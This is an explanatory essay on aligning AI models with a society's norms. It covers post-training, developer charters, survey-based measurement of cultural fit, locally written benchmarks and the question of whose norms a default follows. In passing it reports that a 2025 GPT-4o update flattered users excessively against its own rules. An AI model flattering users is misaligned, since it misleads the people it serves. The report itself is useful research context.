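# Aligning AI models with a society's norms and local values, and the part users play in it

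## What it means for a model to follow a society's norms

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to look up facts and write code, but also to ask how to word a condolence letter, whether to lend a cousin money, or what a grown son owes his parents. Good advice on these personal questions may depend on where someone lives, so advice about the loan that suits a person in Oslo may be wrong for someone in Hanoi.

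The advice changes because norms change. A norm is a shared expectation in a group about what is acceptable in a situation, such as who pays for a meal. Norms rest on values, the things people consider important, such as family duty or personal freedom, and one value guides many judgments. A model follows a society's norms to the extent that its advice and how it behaves toward users fit what people there expect, without the user having to explain those expectations first.

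Most users explain very little, so much depends on a model's default behaviour. Default behaviour is what the model does when neither the user nor the operator has said what they want. The operator is the company or public agency that builds the model into its own service.

### Where default behaviour comes from

A developer first trains a model to continue text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with the assumptions of the people who wrote the text, who are not a representative sample of humanity. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Indian languages typically make up about 0.01% of the training data of large mainstream models, compared with 25% for Param 1, a model that Indian researchers built from scratch. After this stage, the model has no settled way of answering. It will continue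 a sermon on filial duty or a magazine column on setting boundaries with one's parents, depending on which the prompt resembles.

Post-training, which shapes how the model answers people, usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers so that it produces similar ones. In preference optimization, people (or another model in their place) compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one.

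In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced which of the two steps sets the positions a model takes. They started with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models trained only on raw text, saved copies during post-training, and asked the copies 550 questions on 11 contested topics. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They measured a model's value on a topic by the average probability of each stance, and drift by the change in that probability between two copies. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer and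 raised the probability of a supporting one by 0.15.

Preference optimization usually changed the model less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets take nearly the same positions. Even so, one of the three methods Bhatia and colleagues tried raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. When they used pairs of answers that clearly differed in values, preference optimization could also change the model substantially. Their experiments leave out the raw-text stage, so they don't show how much of a stance the model already has before training on example answers.

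Developers also write charters, which are lists of principles used to train or judge a model. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the Spec into hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can lift, and defaults, which are the company's "best guess" at good behaviour when nobody has stated a preference. Staff train models to follow the document and test them against it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 revision, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, added a default on following relevant social norms. Applying that default still requires working out which society's norms are relevant to the user.

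A charter also sets a target that a model may not meet. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the new text. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, even though the Model Spec prohibited this.

The last factor is the operator's instructions. OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, then the operator's, then the user's. A user who asks the model to mock them will generally get mockery, because the policy against abuse is a default, but a hard rule forbids the model from helping with a bomb. Operators can change defaults for everyone who uses their service, but they can't anticipate everything, so the defaults still apply to cases their instructions don't cover.

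### A daughter's question

Suppose the government of a country with two language communities runs a public-services assistant that answers questions about pensions, housing and care in both languages. The assistant uses a general-purpose model, which is built for users everywhere and has one set of default behaviours. A woman writes that her mother has died and her father now lives alone, and she asks whether she has to take him into her home.

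The ministry's instructions to the model cover benefits and office hours. They contain nothing on family duty, so the default determines what she reads. Three candidates:

- Answer X stresses her duty. A child looks after a widowed parent, and the practical question is how to make room for him.
- Answer Y sets out duty and alternatives evenly. Many families would expect her to take him in; others arrange home help, share the care among siblings, or find him a flat nearby.
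- Answer Z puts her own choice first. Nobody can decide this for her, and she should start from what she wants and can manage.

All three can be polite, fluent and free of factual error. Y looks safe, but it also takes a position, because a person who believes a daughter's duty is not up for discussion will feel that listing it beside a rented flat already demotes it. People disagree within each of the two communities as well as between them, so none of the three will suit everybody.

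### Five things that people lump together

People who call a model "culturally aligned" may mean that it uses the local language, gets local facts right, describes local norms accurately, follows those norms, or complies with local law. A model can do each of these without doing the next.

Models often write a language fluently without knowing facts about the societies that speak it. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions from native sources in 11 language groups, all languages the models write well. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 67.9% correctly. The paper's examples of typical failures include a Malay question about how many times mourners among the Murut Kolor people strike the gong at the end of a man's funeral, and how many times at the end of a woman's.

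A model can also have knowledge of a society but perform poorly in its language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) describes models that had more knowledge of China, India and Japan than of Germany or Spain but performed poorly in Chinese and Hindi. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) attributes weak answers in local languages largely to poor command of the language, which hides the model's local knowledge. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the culture of the Igbo of Nigeria. Most showed the same limited knowledge in English as in Igbo, and switching to Igbo mainly made the language worse.

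Knowing facts about a society does not mean knowing its norms. Iranians practise *taarof*, an etiquette of polite refusal and insistence. In a scenario from *We Politely Insist* (2025), a friend at a cinema in Iran offers to buy the popcorn because the other person paid last time. The other person should insist on paying, even after a refusal. A model not yet trained on taarof proposed splitting the bill. Someone who had read ten books on Iranian history could make the same mistake. A single reply like this doesn't show whether the model didn't know the norm or failed to apply it, so it helps to ask about the norm directly. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked four models about norms directly and found that they severely underestimated how much societies differ (*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, 2026).

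A model can also recognise a norm and still break it. In China, a green hat implies that a man's wife is unfaithful, so giving him one is taboo. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 2,000 such taboos, both with a plain yes-or-no question (can one give a Chinese man a green hat?) and with an ordinary request that hid the taboo. In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo but broke it in 68% of cases, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 63%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, still gave an offensive answer to 87% of the hidden-taboo requests in English. These models all date from 2025 or earlier.

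Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, found a milder version of the gap in three open models, using 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. When the prompt named the country and offered two options, the models picked the locally documented behaviour 76–87% of the time. When they wrote advice freely, it matched that behaviour in only 58–75% of cases. Matching advice fell to between 16% and 43% when the prompt also contained a false statement of the norm, for instance that people in Thailand generally criticise others directly. The models had not lost the knowledge. When the researchers blocked the parts of the model that write the answer from reading the false statement, matching advice in Gemma-3-12B rose from 14% to 67%, about the same as when the prompt stated no norm. A mistaken user or an inaccurate web page can therefore override what a model has learned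 about a country.

A model can also apply a norm too strictly. People may recognise a norm and still choose otherwise, but *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports models that treat public courtesy as binding where people allow for personal comfort. Such an assistant would correctly identify what the daughter's neighbours expect, but hold her to it more strictly than they would.

Law is also separate from custom. The "have to" in her question could refer to what the law requires or to what people will think of her. If the law obliges children to help pay for a parent's care but not to house him, and Answer X tells her she must take him in, the answer fits the custom of many families but misleads her about the law. Following custom can also lead a model to help with an illegal act. Daughters who take in a father may usually manage his pension, but if she asks for help signing his name on the bank form,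 an assistant that follows custom would be helping with forgery.

OpenAI's Model Spec has always treated social norms and the law differently, though not very neatly. The first version, from 2024, which OpenAI's *introducing the model spec* outlines, put respect for "social norms and applicable law" into one broad objective but gave legal compliance its own rule. By March 2026, the hard rules covered behaviour that could violate laws, while most matters of manner were defaults, so a user could override a custom but not a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found that the top level now puts more weight on not "violating applicable laws" and less on preventing physical harm, which he thinks is a mistake.

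### Who does the work, and what they want

National models are built or commissioned for one country, usually with public money or backing. Gordon (2026) reports in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* that governments' motives for them vary by region. European governments want to keep personal data at home. Governments in the Middle East and much of Asia hope to grow a local industry, and smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. A national model could meet all of these aims and still give the daughter the same answer as an American chatbot. A model's owner can also differ from its developer. In September 2026, Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, presented an Arabic-language model that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built. India's BharatGen, the government initiative behind Param 1, does name cultural relevance as an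 aim, including for marginalised communities.

Global developers want one model they can offer everywhere, and adjustable defaults spare them from deciding every moral question in every market. Smaller firms see customers whom the big developers serve badly, and they turn to local adaptation, which means changing a model's behaviour to fit a particular country or community. Maritaca in Brazil does this for Portuguese speakers with open-source tools. Votee AI in Hong Kong trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000. Its founder, Pak-Sun Ting, told Gordon that AI is "essentially useless" if it does not cover the language of local schools, hospitals and police.

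Researchers want to measure and explain, so they tend to favor questions they can score. Chen and colleagues included only questions with a single verifiable answer, and they acknowledge that knowing such facts is necessary but not sufficient for cultural alignment.

Communities want a say over how a model portrays them, and often over the data. Masakhane, a research foundation for African languages, has more than 1,000 participants from 30 countries, and local communities manage its research and development, according to Communications of the ACM. The usual obstacle is money, because a community that cannot afford to train a model depends on a state or a company to act on what its members contribute.

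### Where the public can take part

Members of the public, including the service's users, can take part in this process at five points, and their influence can range from token to decisive.

1. Choosing goals. Before anyone trains anything, somebody decides what the assistant is for. Should it advise on family duty at all, or stick to listing services? Do both language communities get the same default?

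2. Supplying data. People can answer surveys, write example answers, or let a developer train on their conversations. It matters which half of the conversation they supply. Real users wrote the questions in WildChat, but GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, and Bhatia and colleagues think its guarded manner is the likely source of the neutrality that their models learned.

3. Writing rules. The public can draft a charter or object to one. OpenAI gathers views through feedback forms, published criticism and organised exercises in "democratic inputs", and its own staff approve the final text.

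4. Judging answers. A developer shows people two answers, they pick the better one, and preference optimization uses the picks. What they can express depends on what they see. If both answers are versions of Z, a thousand judges from the community that favours X have no way of asking for it.

5. Testing. Local people can write the test, grade the answers, or both. For the Igbo test, Uzor and colleagues had native speakers check all 296 questions, and a native speaker graded free-form answers. Automated judges agreed with the human grades on the quality of the language but failed on whether the cultural content was right, so this was work the researchers could not have handed to a machine. They also changed or removed any question on which the speakers could not agree. That makes for a reliable test, but the daughter's question would probably have been among those they threw out.

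## Measuring how well a model matches a society's norms

A test of norms has to keep the questions on which local people disagree. If 70% of people in a country think a daughter should take in her widowed father and 30% do not, there is no single correct answer to grade a model against. Researchers instead compare how often the model gives each answer with how often people do.

### From survey answers to a score

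The human answers usually come from a value survey, a standard questionnaire on values or norms that researchers run in many countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. Many later studies use some version of their procedure:

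1. Put each question to the model with its answer options, and record the probability the model gives each option. A model computes a probability for every possible next word, so researchers can read these off without having it write a reply.
2. For each country, work out the share of respondents who chose each option.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of numbers.
4. Average over all questions. The country with the smallest average distance is the one whose answers the model's most resemble.

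For step 3 they used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares both sets of numbers with the midpoint between them. Call the model's probabilities P, the country's shares Q, and their average M. The formula, as *CultureBank* (2024) gives it, is:

distance = √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) )

D(P‖M) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all options. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

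One of the questions asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. Counting everyone else as choosing democracy, to keep the sum short:

| | Strong economy | Good democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model (P) | 0.0135 | 0.9865 |
| United States (Q) | 0.4120 | 0.5880 |
| Midpoint (M) | 0.2128 | 0.7873 |

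- D(P‖M) = 0.0135 × log₂(0.0135/0.2128) + 0.9865 × log₂(0.9865/0.7873) ≈ 0.267
- D(Q‖M) = 0.4120 × log₂(0.4120/0.2128) + 0.5880 × log₂(0.5880/0.7873) ≈ 0.145

Half of each adds up to 0.206, and the square root of that is 0.45. In Russia, 83.08% chose the economy, and the same calculation gives 0.78. The model is closer to Americans than to Russians on this question, but not close to either.

Across all questions, the answers of the Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Tao and colleagues reported in 2024 that the models they tested leaned towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

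The choice of distance measure can change the result. Jensen–Shannon ignores the order of the options, so if everyone in a country answers "strongly agree", a model that answers "agree" misses by as much as one that answers "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance measures how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match people's. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) used both on Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. By the Wasserstein score, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people less well on questions about religion (89.9%) than on other questions (94.6%). By Jensen–Shannon, it matched them very slightly better on religion.

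### Ninety societies, 150 everyday scenarios

Value surveys cover democracy, God and immigration, but most people don't need a chatbot's advice on these. Eriksson and colleagues tested judgments of everyday behavior. Their human ratings come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviors, such as talking, arguing, kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations, such as being at a party or in a public park.

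The researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate the average rating that people in each named society would give. They saw two patterns and registered both as predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The task measures how accurately a model estimates a society's norms, not whether it follows them.

A model can misjudge the size of the differences between societies or their pattern. Suppose people rate kissing in a park at +1 in one country, 0 in a second and −1 in a third. A model that estimates +0.4, 0 and −0.4 has the pattern right but makes the differences less than half as big as they are. A model that estimates −1, 0 and +1 gets the size right but reverses the pattern. Stretching the first model's estimates to 2.5 times their size would correct them, but stretching or shrinking the second model's estimates would leave the countries in the wrong order.

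Eriksson and colleagues therefore measured the two errors separately. They measured size by dividing the standard deviation (the typical spread) of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. They measured pattern by the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages, which is 1 when they rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. The last column below shows a different correlation, across the 150 scenarios within one society.

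| Model | Size of differences between societies (1 = as surveyed) | Pattern across societies | Pattern within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models' estimates differed between societies by less than half as much as the survey averages did. The correlations across societies are also weak. Even at 0.33, a model's estimates account for only about a tenth of the variation between societies. Noise in the survey averages explains part of the shortfall, but correcting for it only raises the models' differences to between 0.47 and 0.54 of the survey's, and the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

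The models do well within a single society. They rate laughing as appropriate at a party but not at a funeral, and their ratings vary more across scenarios than people's do. A general tendency to avoid extreme ratings therefore can't explain why their ratings for different societies are so similar.

This also means that a model can look very good on a measure that ignores differences between societies. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to the local average than the personal ratings of 82% of the respondents were. A developer could print that in an advertisement, and it would be true of the model with the weakest grasp of which societies differ. (The respondents were giving their own opinions, not guessing the average, so the bar was low.)

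Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviour that people object to as vulgar, which was the second registered prediction. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about vulgarity, so the training text covers it better, though they studied only 15 behaviours. If they are right, a model will be least reliable on norms that people don't write about.

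Errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations between error and the Human Development Index of −0.52 to −0.77. Most of this link disappears once the analysis allows for two other differences, which suggests that it isn't simply favouritism towards rich countries. Richer societies had less unusual norms, and their average ratings varied more between scenarios, both of which make a society easier to estimate.

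### Asking in the local language

Asking the models in the language of the local survey helped a little. In 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in the size of differences between societies. Some of the added difference may come from the languages themselves. Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a good check because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

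Models that are better at a language do not reliably match the views of the people who speak it more closely. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. They compared the share of imagined people in favour with the share in the World Values Survey. Google's Gemma models matched people better as their language skills improved, in all four languages. OpenAI's models showed a clear improvement only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled ones matched worse. Results were also inconsistent for OLMo, a family of models from the research institute AI2.

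The highest correlation between any model and a population was about 0.4, whereas most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95. Another country's survey results would therefore usually have matched a population more closely than any of the models did.

### Leaving the society out

Most users never name their country, so Eriksson and colleagues also asked for ratings with no society in the prompt. Three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But when the researchers compared these ratings with the actual answers of people in the 90 societies, Americans ranked only between 4th and 24th closest.

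A model's defaults may also depend on who built it. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues compared American and Chinese models on statements from real debates and found that each group of models reflected the values of its home country (*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, 2026).

### The people behind the averages

On average, 70% of each society's sample in the everyday-norms study were students, and the mean age was 28. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full sample, but this offers little reassurance because students make up most of that sample. Their other checks are better. Telling GPT-5 to estimate the answers of university students raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30, so a mismatch between the people described in the prompt and those surveyed doesn't explain the poor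 scores. The samples also agreed fairly well with nationally representative surveys on three values, including belief in God (correlations of 0.73 to 0.85). Finding out what the widowed father's generation expects of a daughter would still require surveying older people.

### How far to trust the scores

Rystrøm and colleagues found that when they raised the same topic in different words, the models' answers were less consistent than those of two random samples of people from the same country. A model's consistency predicted its match with people much better than its language skill did.

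In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for this kind of instability. They changed only the layout of 180 survey questions, either reversing the order of the options or asking for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers differed between countries by a standard deviation of 0.114. The layout changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.

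They found the same when models judged cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Changing the rating scale between four, five and six points made a significant difference on five of six cultural dimensions. Asking the model to explain itself first made a difference on three.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison. Whoever designs the question can therefore determine whether the model appears to value lives equally. The neutral answers don't prove that the model is impartial, since post-training can teach a model to give them even if it shows a preference when forced to choose.

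Multiple choice is also a poor guide to what a model writes when it answers freely. Models in the studies by He and Arif recognised norms but then gave advice that broke them. Tests of knowledge can show a similar gap. In the Igbo test by Uzor and colleagues, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation in only 2.3% of its open answers. For values, researchers disagree on whether answering freely strengthens or weakens a model's leanings. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which cultural leanings were stronger in free answers, and another in which five of six free answers by GPT-4 took no side.

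Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their study with two other prompts. One asked directly how appropriate the behaviour is in the named society, and the other used a scale from 0 to 100. Every model still made societies look too similar under every prompt (sizes of 0.39 to 0.55), and the correlations across societies stayed between 0.21 and 0.33.

The ranking of the models changed with the prompt, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation on these scenarios and GPT-5.4 the lowest under the original prompt, but they swapped places under the direct question. The finding that all four models are weak on cultural differences seems solid, but these results don't support a claim that one of them is better than another.

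Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, report something similar for JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. They had it answer as Saudis and as Americans, using a questionnaire by the psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores countries on dimensions such as individualism. The overall difference between the Saudi and American answers was in the same direction as Hofstede's in all eight request formats, although one dimension was reversed.

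Comparing a model's score on Hofstede's questionnaire with a country's published score is common but invalid, because each country score includes a constant that the researcher chooses and nobody has published. Subtracting one of the model's profiles from another removes the constant.

Khan and colleagues don't conclude that such tests are worthless, but they recommend registering predictions in advance, as Eriksson and colleagues did, and having people try to disprove a result before anyone relies on it.

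### What a questionnaire leaves out

Some critics think better questionnaires would not help much. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) objects that these tests use nationality as a stand-in for culture, and that much of culture lies in what people do and feel, which a language model can hardly capture. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) adds that survey answers vary with class and education, while much of what a group recognises as its culture does not.

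*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that earlier studies score each question separately. But people's opinions are correlated. For example, someone who disapproves of divorce is more likely to be religious. A model could match the national figures on both questions and still combine the answers in ways that hardly anyone does.

The daughter's question shows another limit. Suppose 60% of her community favours Answer X (her duty comes first) and 40% favours Answer Z (her own choice comes first). A model that randomly gave X to 60% of daughters and Z to the rest would get a perfect score, but it would be a terrible adviser. She needs an answer that takes account of how her family will react, which the percentages don't measure.

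*CURE* (2025) tries to test for this by having models write out their reasoning about situations where a person's role and the meaning of a gesture matter. This is closer to real use, but someone has to decide what counts as good reasoning, and the obvious people to ask are those who live in the society concerned.

### Tests that local people write and grade

The largest attempt so far is Samiksha, in India. Karya, a company that pays people across India for data work, ran it with Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public involvement in AI. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat et al., 2025) describes the pilot, which covered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

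The team first interviewed five civil-society organisations, most of which already ran chatbots, and drew the list of topics and the grading criteria from these interviews. Then 15 native speakers wrote 810 questions of the kind they would ask a doctor or nurse, for 10 rupees each. A group of 23 people, about half of whom had also written questions, graded three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded voice notes explaining their grades.

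A survey designer would not think of these questions. A woman who had a Caesarean six years ago wants a normal delivery, now that everyone says it is time for another child. Someone else asks what to do when the older women at home say to breastfeed at once and the hospital says to wait. One organisation gave an example that fits Answer Z. If a woman says her family opposes her taking a training course, a chatbot should not tell her "It's your individual freedom, just avoid your family."

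The pilot also showed why people have to do the grading. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, graded the same answers and gave nearly all of them top marks. Their grades correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human grades. People marked answers down for missing information and small factual errors that the models didn't penalize. A developer who tests cultural fit with an AI judge may mostly be measuring which answers AI models rate highly.

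A test written locally may still not be representative. The 15 writers were between 19 and 36 years old, and all but one had been to university. The sample questions also influenced what they wrote, and several wrote about rat bites after seeing an example about snake bites. The organisations disagreed about whether a slightly misleading but reassuring answer is acceptable, and several said they could not speak for users.

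CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the full version has more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human grades, with experts checking a sample. Sri Lanka has run a smaller version.

CIP gives an example of what such a test can catch. A woman writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her, and that she wants to be safe but doesn't want him in jail. The chatbot replies in English that she can complain to a Protection Officer under the Domestic Violence Act. This reply is legally correct and would probably pass an ordinary benchmark, but someone who knows her situation would see that it ignores what she said about jail. Drawing on local counsellors and legal groups, CIP suggests offering her a confidential helpline, or explaining that a court can order her husband not to hurt her without sending him to prison.

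Local tests are hard to compare because each has its own questions. For this reason, OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA*, which presents a test of Indian languages and culture with criteria written by experts, warns against using its scores to rank languages. A ministry choosing a model for its country would want both surveys and local tests, since surveys can compare 90 societies at once and local tests can show what is wrong with an answer in one of them.

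### Checking a claim that a model is "culturally aligned"

- Find out whether the test measured knowledge of local facts, predictions of survey answers or the advice a model gives.
- Check whether the prompt named the country. If it did, the result says little about what a user gets who doesn't mention where they live.
- Look at who the human respondents were, and whether they resemble the people who will use the model.
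- Ask how well another country's answers would have scored. "Closest to Brazil" can still be a long way from Brazil.
- If the claim is about differences between societies, look for both their size and their pattern. Good agreement within one society shows neither.
- See whether the result held when the testers reordered the options, changed the scale or allowed a neutral answer. Be especially wary of rankings with small gaps.
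- Check whether anyone graded free-form answers in the language people there actually write, mixed languages included, and whether the graders were local people or another model.

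## Choosing whose norms the model should follow

Anyone aligning a model with people's norms first has to decide which people. A developer can base the default on the norms of the individual user, a community, a nation, or everyone who uses the model.

Take the woman whose widowed father lives alone. Suppose most people in her country expect brothers and sisters to share a parent's care, her own language community expects a daughter to take him in, and she herself prizes her independence. Her question could then get four different defaults:

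| Whose norms | What the assistant tells her |
|---|---|
| All users | Some families would expect her to take him in and others would not; here are the options (Answer Y) |
| Her nation | Call her siblings and divide up the care |
| Her community | Work out how to make room for him (Answer X) |
| Her own | Start from what she wants and can manage (Answer Z) |

Following all users gives the model little guidance, even though it sounds like the fairest choice. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the set of values everyone shares is effectively empty, because people value conflicting things. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists some values that recur in many cultures, such as safety, relationships and the ability to make one's own choices, but two of these conflict in the daughter's case. A model's users are also a poor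 sample of humanity. *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, warns that people who get poor answers use AI less, so developers collect less data from them and the gap grows.

### The argument for local norms

People who favour local adaptation usually have a nation or a community in mind. Their argument runs like this:

1. Norms differ between societies.
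2. A default imposes some norm.
3. The people affected have a better claim to set it than a foreign company does.
4. So the default should follow local norms.

Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) argue in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning* that a few Western developers now decide what counts as harm or humour in Kannada or Amharic, although no community lets outsiders decide what is unacceptable in its offline life. They want native speakers to write the principles that developers train models on.

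### How much people in one country disagree

Eriksson and colleagues found that norms differ across 90 societies. But a local default also requires people within a society to agree on some norms.

Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries and placed them on five scales of political attitudes. They then worked out how much of the variation lies between people in the same country:

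| Attitudes to | Share of variation within countries | Gap between two compatriots, as a share of the gap between any two people |
|---|---|---|
| Economic policy | 91% | 95% |
| Elites | 78% | 88% |
| Democracy | 70% | 84% |
| Social issues such as abortion | 62% | 79% |
| Religion's role in government | 58% | 76% |

The last column is the square root of the middle one because statisticians measure variation in squared distances. Countries differ most over religion's role in government, but even on that topic, two people from the same country are typically about three-quarters as far apart as two people picked from the whole sample. A country's average is also a poor predictor of how divided its people are, since the two correlate at only −0.23 to +0.24. These figures cover political attitudes, so the shares for family duty could be different.

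Dividing a country by age or education doesn't obviously help. In the median country, people over 65 are more socially conservative than people under 30 by 0.25 standard deviations, while the spread within a country is about 0.85. The effect of education changes direction between regions. People with degrees are more hostile to elites than people with only primary schooling in 36 of 39 sub-Saharan African countries, but less hostile in 33 of 44 countries in Europe and Central Asia.

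In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found larger differences between groups within the same society. They collected value judgments from people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for the Re3Culture dataset. Groups divided by age, gender, region or ethnicity differed by 0.306 on a value questionnaire, nearly as much as the societies did (0.354). However, three of the four societies share Confucian influences, so they may be more alike than most, and small groups differ partly by chance.

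Some evidence also favours using countries. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared World Values Survey answers from groups differing in only one respect. Its results imply that changing the country shifted the answers more than changing the education level did in about 82% of comparisons, and more than changing the gender did in about 92%. This is compatible with the table above, since country predicts a person's answers better than age or gender does but still leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. The comparison left out religion, which, according to *DVMap* (2026), predicts some kinds of values better than country does.

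People may notice disagreement about norms most in their own country. In a five-country study in *Whose Norms?*, participants judged whether someone should follow a cultural norm or a personal preference, and they agreed least when the scenario was set in their own country.

### Why a nation is a poor stand-in for a culture

In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 tests of culture in language models. Like the critics of value surveys, they object to using countries as stand-ins for cultures, and they add that a culture's members disagree about what it is. They also criticize the tests for often treating individual annotators as representatives of a whole culture.

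Languages also don't correspond neatly to national borders. Cohere cites research in which models associated French mainly with France, underrepresented other French-speaking regions, and answered in Bengali when someone wrote in Assamese.

A nation has some advantages as the group whose norms a model follows. It has one government that can commission a model and, for many questions, one set of laws. Researchers also have far more survey data on nations than on the communities inside them.

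The case for following a community's norms is that many questions involve other people. Yao and colleagues argue that a model can't learn what a user's relatives expect of her from her own preferences, but can from knowledge of her community. But somebody has to decide who belongs to the community, and its members may not think alike. In Lebanon, whether someone is Sunni or Shia almost perfectly predicts which party they feel closest to, yet Ibrahim and colleagues found that it explains less than 1% of the variation in attitudes to democracy. A developer who gave each group its own default on democracy would be following a real division that has almost nothing to do with people's views on the subject.

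### Whether a default imposes anything

The assistant has to answer the daughter, and even the balanced Answer Y takes a position. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that one moderate answer can hide that people fall into several camps with incompatible values.

The assistant could ask her first. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) consider a clarifying question the best way to fill in missing context, better than guessing from the user's location or language. This helps, but an assistant that asks "Do you want him to live with you?" is already treating the matter as her choice.

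A model doesn't impose a norm on a user if she can ignore or correct its advice. The strength of a default depends on whether users realise they can change it and whether the model adjusts when they try. In *Whose Norms?*, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini often let a stated preference override a norm, but Mistral-7B almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. The models also let personal preferences override norms more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in most of Asia and the Middle East. Telling a model where a user lives could therefore leave her less free to depart from the norm.

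### Who has the better claim

A foreign company has a weak claim to decide what a daughter owes her father. That doesn't settle who has a strong one.

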